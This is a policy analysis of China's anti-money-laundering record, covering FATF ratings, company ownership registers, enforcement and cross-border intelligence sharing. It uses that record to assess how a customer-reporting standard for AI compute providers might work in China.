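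People could get around the registration rules fairly easily. Registry officials verified entries only through random checks. Chinese law allowed nominees, who hold shares or directorships on behalf of someone else, and did not require them to disclose that they were nominees. Chinese authorities gave the assessors many examples of criminals misusing companies. Most were simple cases in which someone had set up or bought a front company to commit a crime, and the registered contact was often a straw person, who lends a name but has no real role. These companies generally had little trouble getting financial services.

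In 2017, the registry listed more than nine million companies as rule-breakers but terminated only 28 for false registration. About seven million of those listed had only failed to file an annual report, and many of them may have been dormant, so the total overstates the problem. But more than a million were listed because nobody, including the authorities, could reach them through their registered contact. That is a fairly obvious sign of a front company, and Chinese officials could not show that they had followed it up. They said they preferred to prosecute the people behind a company, who face heavier penalties than the company does.

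An official who wanted to know a company's real owner had three options, all of them poor:

- The company register gave the shareholders, who might be straw persons.
- A bank might have identified the owner, but most banks had not checked, and a company with no account at a Chinese institution would have no bank file at all.
- The police could demand information from the company, but the company had no duty to hold it.

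The police did not see this as much of a problem. Regional officers said they found the people behind front companies by tracing payments. The assessors concluded from the officers' examples that this usually led to whoever received the money first. That may be enough to catch a fraudster, but it is less useful for finding out who controls a company that has done nothing obviously illegal, which a regulator would often want to know about a customer renting thousands of chips.

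This weakness affects both predictions. A Chinese cloud provider would have faced the same obstacle as a bank, and the Chinese government could not have told a foreign regulator who owned a company if nobody in China had found out. The FATF described the lack of ownership information as an obstacle to exchanging it with other countries. China was already building a database at the PBC, where banks would record the owners they had identified. The assessors welcomed it, but its quality would depend on the banks' own checks.

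### Officials and state bodies

Banks are supposed to take extra care with politically exposed persons, meaning people in important public positions, their families and their close associates, because they may have taken bribes or stolen public money. Chinese rules required the extra checks for foreign officials but not for Chinese ones, and the FATF rated China partially compliant. It called the gap a serious vulnerability in a country where corruption is one of the main sources of criminal money. In practice, banks probably gave Chinese officials a higher risk score once they had recognized them, but they took no specific measures as a result. The FATF also warned that hidden company ownership was making corruption harder to fight.

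A second gap was that the PBC's 2017 notice exempted Communist Party bodies, government agencies, courts, the military, the armed police and some public institutions from ownership checks. A bank does not need to investigate who owns a ministry, and the assessors accepted the exemption for state authorities, but not for the other bodies.

State-owned companies were not on that list, but the national risk assessment did classify them as low-risk. Officials explained that nobody sets up a state-owned company to commit crimes. The assessors replied that people misuse existing ones, as many of China's corruption cases showed.

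Beijing does pursue corrupt officials. Prosecutors brought about 71,000 corruption and bribery cases between 2013 and 2017. Courts also convicted 115 people under a law that makes officials explain any wealth well beyond their lawful income. But the government had not asked banks to help by treating officials as a special category of customer. I suspect it preferred to keep this work inside Party and state agencies, though it may just have been slow to adopt a requirement that the FATF extended to domestic officials only in 2012.

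The exemption could matter more for compute than it does in banking, because foreign governments would be particularly interested in large training runs for the Chinese military or state research bodies. If China copied the banking exemption, a provider would record a military customer's name but would not have to find out who was directing the work. Other governments would probably want similar exemptions for their own armed forces, so the issue is likely to be difficult to negotiate, whatever China's record.

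### Supervision

At the end of 2017, the PBC had 5,366 staff nationwide for anti-money-laundering examinations. It carried out 605 on-site inspections that year, 431 of them at banks. But it rated 900 banks as high-risk, so even if every bank inspection had covered a different high-risk bank, more than half would have been left out. In insurance, by contrast, it made 82 inspections although it considered only 32 companies high-risk. The FATF concluded that the PBC was inspecting too few banks for the risk they posed. The PBC's risk ratings also started from the institutions' self-assessments, which the assessors considered weak.

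Fines across the whole financial sector averaged about RMB 41 million (roughly $6 million) a year from 2012 to 2017. The annual total rose from RMB 13 million in 2012 to RMB 107 million in 2017, and the number of individuals fined rose from 32 to 695. But each fine was still small, and the assessors did not think fines of this size would deter anyone. One bank with about RMB 8.5 trillion in assets paid RMB 7.9 million for violations at 26 locations, which is less than one yuan for every million yuan of assets.

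Fines may be a poor measure of the PBC's influence, however. The 22 largest institutions had spent more than RMB 10 billion since 2015 on staff, systems and training because the PBC had ordered them to improve, about forty times the total fines from 2012 to 2017. The PBC was also starting to enforce the new ownership rules, and sanctions for ownership failures rose from 57 in 2015 to 119 in 2017. So Chinese regulators can make large companies spend money on compliance, but the FATF found that compliance overall had not improved much and had worsened in some respects.

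The FATF's report contains two figures for the number of institutions that the PBC sanctioned in 2017, 255 and 429, and does not explain the difference. The larger figure may include penalties other than fines. The number rose sharply after 2012 by either figure, but I would not rely on the exact rate of increase.

China also did little to supervise its banks' operations abroad. Its five biggest banks had 1,270 overseas branches, which held about 12% of their assets, and the PBC did not inspect any of them on site. It relied on the banks' annual reports and on their duty to notify it of major events. In the years before the evaluation, nearly 50 Chinese financial groups a year also had trouble getting information from their own foreign branches and subsidiaries, in some cases because of local data protection laws. Chinese cloud companies with data centers abroad could have the same problem,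 and a compute standard would need to specify which government inspects those data centers.

### What China did well

The FATF rated China's coordination and its understanding of risk as substantial. By then 23 government departments belonged to the joint conference on money laundering. The State Council (China's cabinet) approved the conference's conclusions, and national auditors checked whether departments had carried out their plans. Officials had analyzed 680,000 court judgments for the national risk assessment. The assessors' main complaint was that this approach missed laundering that never reached a court.

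The rating seems a little generous, given that the same departments had failed for a decade to agree on rules for estate agents and lawyers.

Confiscation is the more impressive result. Chinese courts confiscated more than RMB 123 billion between 2013 and 2017, and the annual amount taken directly from the proceeds of crime rose from RMB 2.9 billion to RMB 35 billion over that period. Police and courts could query banks electronically and freeze accounts. By March 2018 they had made 39 million inquiries and frozen RMB 202 billion. The confiscation totals come from published judgments, and the assessors had no independent count to compare them with. Many judgments are unpublished, so the true total is probably higher.

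From 2014 to 2016, China brought back 2,566 fugitives and RMB 8.6 billion from abroad under a campaign called Operation Fox Hunt. Chinese officials recovered much of the money by persuading or negotiating with the fugitives directly, which is outside the FATF's standards and is weak evidence of cooperation between governments. But China did work closely with New Zealand to recover the assets of a former company chairman who had become a New Zealand citizen. It gave New Zealand evidence on 450 bank accounts and statements from more than 50 witnesses, and the two countries shared the NZ$43 million recovered. China can evidently assemble detailed financial records for a foreign government when it wants the outcome.

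Most of the better ratings were for work that the state does itself, such as planning, investigating and seizing assets. The worst ratings on customer checks and ownership were for work that required private businesses to ask their own customers awkward questions, or required someone to record the answers before a crime had occurred. If this carries over to compute, a Chinese ministry could probably find out who was using a particular cluster by asking the provider, even if the provider's routine records were poor. That would help the Chinese government more than it would help a common standard, which depends on records made before anyone suspects a problem.

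### China's reply

The PBC's response in April 2019 was mostly positive. In the version CAMLMAC published, the PBC welcomed the FATF's view that China had the foundation for a sound system. It also acknowledged many of the main criticisms, including low penalties, poor transparency of ownership and the lack of supervision of non-financial businesses. It called the recommendations helpful and said that Chinese departments would draw on the "appropriate" ones in light of national conditions.

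The PBC did not accept the whole evaluation, writing that "improperness is inevitable in some aspects" because of FATF members' different legal systems and cultures and limits in the evaluation procedure and timetable. Peng and Han (2019), in *China Needs to Fight Nonfinancial Money Laundering, Global Body Finds*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, also reported the objections about legal and cultural differences and limited time. Three weeks is short for a country of China's size, but the PBC did not identify any finding it considered wrong, so outsiders cannot test the objection. The limited time also can't explain the findings on ownership, which rest largely on the text of Chinese law and on China's own risk assessment.

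In a few places, the PBC's summary was more favorable than the FATF's report. It said financial institutions had "a full understanding" of their obligations, while the FATF had called that understanding satisfactory and added that the institutions did not sufficiently understand the risks. The PBC also left out the missing checks on Chinese officials, although the FATF had made fixing this one of its priorities for reform.

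## What China changed after 2019

Since the 2019 evaluation, China has rewritten most of its anti-money-laundering rules, including some that assessors had criticized in 2007. There is much less evidence about whether its banks know their customers any better.

### The re-ratings

The FATF reconsidered some of China's technical ratings in October 2020, October 2021 and November 2022. The number of Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant rose from 22 to 25 in the first round and to 31 of 40 in the second. The third round didn't change that number, because the two Recommendations that improved only went from non-compliant to partially compliant. That left China compliant with 9 Recommendations, largely compliant with 22, partially compliant with 5 and non-compliant with 4. This appears to have been the last re-rating before the current evaluation.

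These follow-up reports rate China's rules, and the FATF stated in both 2021 and 2022 that it had not examined whether the system had become more effective. The "low" ratings for preventive measures and company ownership therefore still stand, regardless of any changes in Chinese banks' practices since 2018.

A follow-up is also a much smaller exercise than an evaluation. In 2021, an official from the Greek finance ministry and a lawyer from Russia's FIU reviewed China's request for better ratings. In 2022, one legal adviser from Portugal's central bank did the analysis, and the FATF adopted the report by written procedure.

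Most of the nine upgrades to a passing grade have little to do with the duties in a compute standard. The rules on customer checks, records and suspicious-transaction reports already had passing grades in 2019, and their ratings have not changed.

| Recommendation | 2019 | November 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R.10 Customer due diligence | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| R.11 Records | Compliant | Compliant |
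| R.12 Politically exposed persons | Partially compliant | Partially compliant |
| R.20 Suspicious-transaction reports | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |
| R.24 Company ownership | Non-compliant | Partially compliant |
| R.26 Supervision of financial institutions | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
| R.28 Supervision of non-financial businesses | Non-compliant | Non-compliant |
| R.29 Financial intelligence unit | Partially compliant | Largely compliant |
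| R.40 Other international cooperation | Largely compliant | Largely compliant |

Six of the nine upgrades came in 2021. They covered the money laundering offense, non-profit organizations, wire transfers, internal controls, the FIU, and help with foreign requests to freeze or confiscate assets. The upgrade for internal controls is relevant to compute because it came from new duties on payment companies, which are technology firms that mostly meet their customers online. These companies now have to run training programs, set up independent audits, and design controls to fit their own risks.

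The FATF refused to raise its rating of China's financial intelligence unit in 2020, but raised it a year later, after China launched a computer system that gave every part of the unit access to the same reports. China had still not applied unconditionally to join the Egmont Group, but the FATF treated this as a minor shortcoming. It would be a bigger problem under a standard that relied on governments exchanging customers' names.

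The FATF did not raise China's rating for penalties in 2021. It accepted that the maximum penalties for financial institutions were now high enough to deter them, but China had sent no new documentation on businesses outside the financial sector. China still had nine failing grades in November 2022, although the FATF's three-year period for fixing them had passed.

### The ownership register

China's 2022 upgrade on company ownership shows that a rating can improve well before practice does. A regulation in force since March 2022 required companies and partnerships to report their beneficial owners to the registration authority and set penalties for those that did not. The FATF raised China's rating on R.24 to partially compliant that November. But the measures that set out what companies had to file, and by when, took effect only in November 2024, so companies did not have to file for the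 first two years of the higher rating.

Under the 2024 measures, a beneficial owner is someone who ultimately holds at least 25% of a company, is entitled to at least 25% of its profits or votes, or controls it in some other way. This definition is broader than the shareholding test that many banks used in 2018. New companies report their beneficial owners when they register, and existing ones had until 1 November 2025 to do so.

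The measures contain a large exemption. A company with registered capital of up to RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) does not have to file if it declares that all its shareholders are natural persons and that nobody else controls or benefits from it. The trading company in the earlier example could use this exemption if the retired schoolteacher signed a false declaration. Registered capital also doesn't limit what a company can spend, so a small company with a wealthy backer could rent a lot of computing power without naming the backer in the register.

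In 2022, the FATF noted that China still had no measures for nominee shareholders and directors or for bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate. China also had not assessed how criminals might misuse different kinds of companies.

The market regulator collects the filings and passes them to the PBC, which runs the register. Government authorities can consult it, as can banks and other businesses with anti-money-laundering duties. The PBC plans to rely on these users to report errors. That could work fairly well for companies with active bank accounts, if the banks investigate ownership themselves rather than copying the register.

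Cloud companies have no anti-money-laundering duties, so China would have to change the access rules before compute providers could use the register. The public can't see it either. A foreign regulator that wanted to know who owned a Chinese customer would still have to ask the Chinese government, though the register makes the government more likely to have that information.

It is hard to tell how many companies have filed ownership information. *中国人民银行召开2026年下半年工作会议* (2026), the text of a PBC statement published by the news outlet Yicai (第一财经), lists ownership filing among the work done in the first half of 2026 but gives no number. Even a complete count would not show how many filings were accurate. A better measure would be how often banks and police found that the person in the register was not the real owner.

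### The revised law and the rules under it

The legislature made self-laundering a crime in December 2020, with effect from March 2021. Previously, an official who took a bribe and hid the money in a relative's account could go to prison for bribery but not for laundering, although the relative could face a laundering charge. Prosecutors can now charge the official with both crimes, but the change has little to do with checking customers.

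China began revising its Anti-Money Laundering Law in 2020. The legislature passed the revised law in November 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. It gives the beneficial ownership register a basis in statute. It also lists the non-financial businesses that have anti-money-laundering duties when they do certain kinds of work, including real-estate agents, law firms, accountants, notaries and dealers in precious metals. The 2006 law had left that list for later.

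China raised the maximum fine for a bank whose failings lead to money laundering from RMB 5 million to RMB 10 million, or to twice the amount laundered if that amount is at least RMB 10 million. Companies that hide their owners risk much less. A company that refuses to correct its ownership filing faces a fine of up to RMB 50,000, which would do little to deter a customer spending millions on chips.

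New customer due diligence rules for financial institutions followed in January 2026. They require institutions to match their checks to the risk, asking risky customers more questions and others fewer. The PBC had issued an earlier version in January 2022 but suspended it shortly before it was due to take effect, citing technical reasons. That version would have made banks ask every customer who deposited or withdrew more than RMB 50,000 in cash about the source or purpose of the money, and many people objected. The final rules dropped this blanket requirement. Even in China, the public can resist a customer-checking rule if it affects ordinary people. A compute rule would be easier to introduce in this respect, since very few people rent thousands of chips.

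The asset-freezing rules of February 2026 implement another part of the revised law. In 2022, the FATF found that China had no general legal duty to freeze the assets of people on United Nations sanctions lists without delay, and no law forbidding companies to give them money. The revised law requires every organization and individual in China to stop providing listed people with funds or with "financial and other services." In principle, then, a Chinese cloud company must already refuse customers on those lists, but this duty is much narrower than a duty to identify its other customers.

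### What the IMF found

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviews the financial systems of large economies every few years. Its *Technical Note on Anti-Money Laundering/Combating the Financing of Terrorism* (2025) is the most detailed outside account of Chinese practice since the FATF's 2018 visit. IMF staff completed the note in October 2025 and published it in November, but much of it describes the position before the ownership measures took effect in November 2024. For example, the note urges China to finish revising a law whose revised version had already been in force for ten months. It is therefore better evidence about 2023 and early 2024 than about the present.

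PBC officials told the IMF that banks now understood and followed the rules better. The PBC supervises these banks, and the note gives no test results to support its view. The officials said that payment companies other than the two largest still struggled to run effective controls, especially those belonging to technology groups whose main business was not finance and which paid less attention to compliance. Large Chinese cloud providers also belong to technology groups, so the payment companies may be a better guide than the banks to how cloud providers would initially handle compute reporting.

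The IMF found that banks and payment companies still had trouble with the concept of beneficial ownership, much as the FATF had found in 2018. Several more years of guidance and penalties had evidently not fixed this, although institutions could not yet check the owners they identified against a full register. Chinese rules still did not require extra checks on Chinese officials.

The PBC was also changing how it decides which institutions to inspect. The old method relied heavily on institutions' size and their answers to questionnaires. The new one uses more data and gives more weight to inspectors' findings. Trials began in 2021, but the PBC had used the new method to assess only about 300 of some 5,000 institutions. For most of the others, it still relied on results that the IMF considered outdated.

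The old method generally rated rural banks as medium or low risk because they were small. In 2022, a scandal broke at four rural banks in Henan province, reportedly involving about RMB 40 billion. Criminals had allegedly gained positions in the banks' ownership and management, so the regulators had missed who controlled banks they had licensed themselves. A compute regulator that looked mainly at the biggest providers could similarly miss a customer who spread a training run across several small ones.

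China updated its national risk assessment after 2017 and again rated the overall risk of money laundering as medium, with telephone and internet fraud now the biggest threat. The government sent the update to selected authorities, industry associations and businesses but did not publish it, telling the IMF that it was too sensitive and that criminals could use it. The IMF suggested publishing a version without the sensitive parts, partly because foreign authorities would benefit from it.

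China's decision to keep its national risk assessment confidential is some evidence about what it would share with foreign governments. The assessment contains general analysis, and a government that keeps this confidential will probably be at least as careful with the names of individual customers. However, China might be willing to send information privately to one foreign agency even if it would not publish it.

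### Fines and inspections

PBC figures in the IMF note show a big increase in penalties, nearly all of it on payment companies.

| Year | Banks sanctioned | Bank fines (RMB million) | Payment companies sanctioned | Payment company fines (RMB million) | Total for all financial institutions (RMB million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 327 | 223 | 8 | 41 | 264 |
| 2022 | 292 | 225 | 15 | 127 | 364 |
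| 2023 | 295 | 229 | 15 | 2,212 | 2,500 |

Fines totaled RMB 2.5 billion in 2023, more than twenty times the 2017 figure, but 15 payment companies accounted for about RMB 2.2 billion of it. Most of that probably came from the penalties the PBC announced in July 2023 against Alipay and Tenpay, the two dominant payment companies. Those penalties also covered other kinds of violation. Bank fines barely changed over the three years and averaged less than RMB 0.8 million per sanctioned bank in 2023, but they still totaled about twice what the whole financial sector had paid in 2017.

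The 2023 figure shows that the PBC can impose a very large fine on a powerful technology company. It is weaker evidence of steady enforcement, because Beijing had been tightening control over its big technology companies since 2020, and the fines came near the end of that campaign.

China has enforced its currency controls more strictly than its anti-money-laundering rules. In 2022, the foreign exchange regulator handled more than a thousand violations and collected over RMB 1 billion in fines and forfeitures, almost three times what the PBC imposed for money laundering failures that year. The comparison is rough because the two agencies punish different conduct, but it is consistent with the government enforcing hardest when money is leaving the country.

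More recent penalties relate more directly to customer checks. The Beijing Daily (北京日报) article *剑指反洗钱！央行六周连开66张罚单* (2026) reported that the PBC published 66 anti-money-laundering penalties within six weeks in September and October 2026, covering 14 institutions and 52 individuals and totaling about RMB 65 million. All seven institutions in the latest batch, including four of the country's biggest state-owned banks, had failed to identify customers properly. Two of those four, Agricultural Bank of China and Bank of China, had also dealt with customers whose identity they did not know.

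These cases do not necessarily mean that the new rules have failed. Much of the conduct probably dates from before 2025, because the charge of failing to carry out "customer identification" uses the 2006 law's term, while the revised law's term is "due diligence". The penalties also show that inspectors are finding problems. But banks that had spent heavily on compliance for years were still failing to identify customers properly, which is the most basic step.

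The fines remain small for companies of this size. Postal Savings Bank of China received the largest, RMB 17.4 million, and forfeited RMB 290 in illegal gains. The fine was about one-millionth of the bank's assets of more than RMB 17 trillion, roughly the same proportion as for the bank that the FATF singled out in 2019. The individual penalties may have more effect on behavior, because a manager who has been fined has a personal reason to check customer files carefully.

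Inspection plans have become more regular. The PBC's plan for 2020 to 2023 included 111 high-risk banks, and its strategy for 2024 to 2027 requires inspecting each bank at least once in a three-year period. But a reorganization closed its county branches and left fewer staff with supervisory duties. PBC officials said the remaining staff would be more skilled. Inspecting every bank will be hard with fewer inspectors, unless many of the inspections are brief.

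### The current evaluation

China's new evaluation reportedly runs from November 2025, when its first submission would have been due, to February 2027. This fits FATF's *Calendrier d'évaluations*, the French version of its calendar, which lists June 2026 as the possible date of the visit.

Neither the FATF's calendar nor the PBC's public statements confirm that the visit to China took place. The calendar is approximate, since the visit to the United States took place in March 2026, a month later than planned (FATF, 2026). At its August meeting, the PBC listed the evaluation among its tasks for the second half of the year. In the Yicai article *央行反洗钱局：推动反洗钱落地见效，聚焦风险突出重点领域*, 齐 (2026) quoted a PBC official as saying that preparations for the evaluation entered the final sprint in 2026.

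The official's remark, reported in late November, is consistent with either possibility, because a country still has plenty to do after a visit. But the FATF requires at least 29 weeks between the end of a visit and the discussion, so for a discussion in February 2027 the visit must have ended by about the end of July 2026. If assessors came later, the result will probably come later too.

The autumn penalties would be a mildly encouraging sign if the visit was on time, because the PBC was then still punishing banks when doing so could no longer improve its marks. If the visit was late, the penalties may have been part of the preparations.

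China will also face a stricter test on company ownership than it did in 2019. The FATF revised R.24 in March 2022 to require countries to have a register of beneficial owners or an equally efficient alternative, and it tightened the rules on nominees. If China gets another "partially compliant" rating in 2027, it may still have improved considerably.

### Reform and the inspection calendar

The dates of the reforms suggest that evaluations influence when China acts. The table shows time before June 2026, the possible date of the visit.

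| Reform | FATF first criticized the gap | In force | Time before June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-laundering offense | 2007 | March 2021 | More than 5 years |
| Detailed ownership reporting | 2007 | November 2024 | 19 months |
| Duties on non-financial businesses in the revised law | 2007 | January 2025 | 17 months |
| New due diligence rules | 2007 | January 2026 | 5 months |
| New asset-freezing rules | 2007 | February 2026 | 4 months |

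China issued some of its earlier rules close to a deadline as well. In March and April 2022, it adopted procedures for adding people to sanctions lists and removing them. The FATF considered these procedures in the follow-up report it adopted that November.

The timing also has other explanations. Major Chinese laws often take several years to draft, and work on revising this one began long before the visit. Telephone and internet fraud also gave the government a strong domestic reason to find out who was behind accounts and front companies. Without the FATF, China would probably have passed a similar law eventually, but it might have left out foreign priorities such as the duty to freeze the assets of people and groups on UN sanctions lists.

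China also left less to the last minute than it did with its 2018 notice on non-financial businesses. The main law would have been in force for 17 months by June 2026, long enough for assessors to ask for cases, but they would have had much less to examine on the due diligence and freezing rules.

This record is more encouraging about domestic implementation than the 2019 ratings alone. China eventually wrote almost every rule the FATF had asked for, and it did so faster when an inspection was approaching. But compulsory filing started 17 years after the first criticism of China's ownership data. Pressure from scheduled inspections seems to have shortened the last part of that delay, and a compute standard without them would lose much of that pressure.

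## How often China shared financial intelligence with other countries

Most of China's reforms since 2019 concern what banks and companies must report to the Chinese government. There is less evidence about what the government shares with other countries, and the best evidence is fairly old.

From 2012 to 2016, foreign financial intelligence units (FIUs) sent 1,244 requests to CAMLMAC, the part of China's FIU that deals with them. CAMLMAC provided information 941 times and sent 34 requests of its own. The FATF's 2019 evaluation, which reported these numbers, rated China's rules on such cooperation (R.40) "largely compliant" but the practice (Immediate Outcome 2) only "moderate". The assessors found only minor gaps in the rules, such as the lack of a process for prioritizing requests, but were less satisfied with how China used its powers.

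### Requests and replies

| Year | Requests received | Times information provided | Provided as a share of received | Requests sent | Received for each one sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 187 | 182 | 97% | 7 | 27 |
| 2013 | 202 | 151 | 75% | 6 | 34 |
| 2014 | 175 | 132 | 75% | 9 | 19 |
| 2015 | 313 | 164 | 52% | 4 | 78 |
| 2016 | 367 | 312 | 85% | 8 | 46 |
| Total | 1,244 | 941 | 76% | 34 | 37 |

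The percentages are not exact response rates, so the true share of requests that China answered could be higher or lower than 76%. The FATF does not define what counts as providing information. One request might have led to two replies, and the total might include information that China volunteered. China would also have answered some requests from late in one year during the next.

Late replies can explain only a little of the gap between requests and replies. If CAMLMAC took two months on average to answer, it would answer about a sixth of each year's requests the following year. About 52 replies would then have moved from 2015 into 2016, and about 29 from 2014 into 2015. That would have lowered the 2015 total by about 23, while the actual shortfall was 149.

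The assessors called the gap a concern. Chinese officials said they could find much of the information they needed in China. That might explain why China asked other countries for so little, but not why foreign requests went unanswered.

CAMLMAC provided information almost twice as often in 2016 as in 2015, even though requests rose by only 17%. But more than half of the increase went to Macau.

China sent very few requests. By the time of the evaluation it had agreements with 52 foreign financial intelligence units, but over the five years it had sent requests to only eight jurisdictions. China's own risk assessment recognized that criminals often moved their proceeds abroad, so its investigators should have had many reasons to request information. The FATF attributed the low number to how few money laundering cases China investigated. Police usually settled for solving the original crime,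 such as fraud or bribery, and did not need to know where the money went.

### Who received the information

| Partner | Times China provided information | Share of total | Requests China sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macau | 378 | 40% | 1 |
| Singapore | 85 | 9% | 3 |
| Belgium | 77 | 8% | 0 |
| Japan | 72 | 8% | 0 |
| France | 70 | 7% | 0 |
| Hong Kong | 63 | 7% | 23 |
| Russia | 44 | 5% | 0 |
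| South Korea | 44 | 5% | 0 |
| United States | 23 | 2% | 3 |
| Turkmenistan | 8 | 1% | 0 |
| Others | 77 | 8% | 4 |
| Total | 941 | 100% | 34 |

The FATF's table appears to misprint the United States figure for 2013 as 10. The American total and the total for that year add up only if the figure is 0, which would mean that all 23 American items date from 2016.

Macau and Hong Kong received 47% of the information China provided and 71% of its requests. Both are Chinese territories with their own FIUs and legal systems, so exchanges with them are weak evidence of how Beijing treats foreign governments. Excluding them, China provided information 500 times in five years. The annual number rose from 77 in 2012 to 167 in 2016, a real improvement from a low base.

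China gave more information to Belgium, Japan and France than to Russia. That counts against the idea that it shares only with political friends, although Russia may have asked for less. The FATF does not break down the requests China received by country, so outsiders cannot calculate how often China answered each country.

If the table really shows the top ten recipients, Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia each received at most eight items in five years. Some may have asked for little, or asked through the police.

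### Delays and thin replies

In 2016, CAMLMAC answered urgent requests within six to eight working days on average, and others within about two months. Its partners said non-urgent requests took one to four months, with faster replies to countries in the Asia-Pacific region.

China took longer to answer questions about company ownership. In the two cases it showed the assessors, the answers took two and five months. China presumably chose reasonably good examples, so other replies may have been slower. The delays were partly due to poor ownership data within China. Under a compute standard, a regulator that waited five months to learn who owned a customer might get the answer after the customer had finished training its model.

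The quality of the replies also varied. Hong Kong, Macau and some FIUs in the Asia-Pacific region were satisfied with them. Others found cooperation with China formalistic, meaning they received a correct reply with little information in it, or no reply at all. Some said CAMLMAC provided only information already in its database.

That complaint fits how China had divided the work. CAMLMAC could ask a bank to correct or complete a report, but to get anything further, such as the file on how the customer opened the account, it had to pass the case to the PBC's Anti-Money Laundering Bureau or a provincial branch. It could do this for a foreign partner in individual cases, but sending what it already had was much easier. AML Intelligence (2020), a trade publication, reported that the FATF still found in its 2020 follow-up that China's FIU lacked the power to request the information it needed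 for thorough analysis.

The database held reports of suspicious transactions and of large ones, including any transfer abroad by an individual of at least RMB 200,000, or $10,000 in foreign currency. That might be enough for a foreign partner tracing a payment, but probably not for one trying to learn who controlled a company.

A compute standard could partly avoid this problem by requiring providers to report the names and owners of large customers to their own government. Even a minimal reply could then include this information, because it would already be in a national database. Otherwise, a Chinese regulator would have to request it from providers each time, and CAMLMAC's record suggests that the regulator often wouldn't.

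Other countries have some of the same faults. Egmont Group's *EUII Group Horizontal Analysis of IO2 and IO6* (2026) found that slow answers and few unprompted disclosures were recurring weaknesses in jurisdictions with moderate or low effectiveness.

### Police, courts and regulators

FIUs are only one channel, and a rather small one in China's case. The table below shows how many requests went through the others, though the FATF's figures do not all cover the same years.

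| Channel | Period | Requests China received | Requests China sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FIU | 2012–2016 | 1,244 | 34 |
| Police | 2012–2017 | 13,946 | 1,506 |
| Legal assistance through the Ministry of Justice | 2012–2016 | 1,228 | 123 |
| Securities regulator | 2012–2016 | 434 | 51 |
| Extradition | 2012–2017 (sent: to mid-2018) | 34 | 103 |

Police channels were by far the busiest. The United States alone sent about 230 requests a year through them, while CAMLMAC gave the American FIU information 23 times in five years. China had 72 police liaison officers in 35 countries, which the assessors considered a quick and efficient way to collect information. About 13% of the incoming police requests concerned money laundering. The FATF does not report how many China answered.

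Mutual legal assistance, in which one country formally asks another for evidence or for action such as freezing assets, was slower. Several Chinese ministries received these requests, and each first checked whether a request met the legal conditions. This check could take up to five weeks, or only days in urgent cases, before the request went to the office that would carry it out. Some countries gave good examples of Chinese assistance, but others complained of delays and of requests left unanswered without a valid explanation. China has since improved its rules on freezing and confiscating assets for other countries, and the FATF now rates them compliant.

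The securities regulator has the best figures. It provided information to its foreign counterparts 434 times and, according to the FATF, accepted 99.8% of requests. These exchanges, between regulators about the companies they oversee, are closer to what a compute standard would need than a police investigation is. But the regulator could not carry out inquiries in China on a foreign counterpart's behalf, so accepting a request may have meant little more than sending documents it already held. None of these exchanges concerned money laundering. For anti-money-laundering supervision, the PBC had agreements with only four counterparts, in Argentina, Australia, Macau and Russia.

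Customs officers were also active. In 2017, they exchanged intelligence with foreign countries more than 1,000 times and processed 225 foreign requests.

Extradition was the only channel in the table through which China made more requests than it received, which fits its long-standing interest in pursuing fugitives. It sent 103 requests to 34 countries and received 34 requests, of which it granted four. The FATF considered the explanations for not granting the other 30 reasonable. In many cases the requesting country had not supplied enough information, and in some it withdrew the request.

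The assessors learned least about cooperation against terrorist financing. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, handles terrorism cases. Chinese officials said the data on its cooperation was confidential, so the FATF had no evidence on which to judge whether that cooperation was effective. Many intelligence services would have been just as reluctant, but the case shows that China may withhold even general evidence when a subject involves national security. The customers of the largest AI data centers could easily be such a subject. A compute standard would probably get more information from China if an economic ministry handled the requests.

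### A case that started in Singapore

The FATF's report describes one case in detail. Q, a Chinese official whom prosecutors suspected of embezzling public funds, fled abroad in 2011. Interpol issued a notice for his arrest that November.

In May 2015, Singapore's FIU told CAMLMAC that Q had bank, investment, mortgage and credit card accounts at a bank in Singapore and was the beneficial owner of a company and a fund in the British Virgin Islands. Singapore appears to have volunteered this information.

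CAMLMAC then searched its own records, analyzing more than 700 accounts and 270,000 large or suspicious transactions, and traced Q's money to the accounts of two people suspected of running underground banks, which move money across borders without a license. It passed the results to Chinese investigators, who found that Q had also taken out a mortgage abroad. In May 2018, they asked a foreign FIU, through CAMLMAC, about the houses he had bought and received the addresses, the owners' names and the mortgage details.

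Chinese authorities sent intelligence and evidence to American investigators, who were also looking into Q and his former wife. US prosecutors charged both with money laundering and immigration fraud. According to the FATF, the Chinese evidence helped confirm that Q had bought most of the properties with embezzled money.

All the governments involved benefited, and China supplied evidence that an American court could use. The case is good evidence that CAMLMAC has the skills and data to trace complicated payments. It is weaker evidence that China is willing to share information, because Beijing had been trying to catch Q for years. Singapore supplied the name of the person behind a company, the kind of information that China most often failed to give other countries.

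Under a compute standard, China would have a similar reason to cooperate if a Chinese company's stolen software turned up on rented chips in another country. It would have much less reason to answer a question about a customer the Chinese government supported.

The timing of the request about the houses is also a reason for some caution. It came three years after Singapore's tip and two months before the FATF's assessors arrived in Beijing. Investigators may only just have found the mortgage, but the request also gave China a recent example to show the assessors.

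### Outside the Egmont Group

Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) lists 182 members, including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan but not mainland China. Membership could have changed since the list was drawn up, and members met later, in July 2026 (Egmont Group, *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs' Statement*, 2026), but there is no clear sign that China has joined.

China attached a condition when it applied to join the Egmont Group in 2005, but the FATF's 2019 report does not specify it. Taiwan is the most likely obstacle, because Beijing considers it part of China and objects to its taking part in international bodies as a separate country. The same report calls it "Chinese Taipei", a name that Beijing tolerates in some organizations, but the Egmont Group lists it as "Taiwan". Taiwan is also well established in the group, so the other members are unlikely to push it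 out or rename it to suit Beijing. It has had a senior officer on loan to the group's secretariat since 2015 and helps pay for the group's training center. In November 2026, the group announced that Taiwan's FIU had won that year's award for the best case.

Russia, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela are all members of the Egmont Group, so general political hostility is a poor explanation for China's absence. China has taken part in the Asia/Pacific Group alongside Taiwan since 2009, so a compromise over Taiwan is possible. Egmont's rules on FIU independence may be another obstacle. In July 2025, the heads of its member FIUs endorsed a project to strengthen that independence, which will involve enforcement procedures. In 2018, at least, FIU staff in China's provincial central bank branches needed the branch president's approval to pass on a case.

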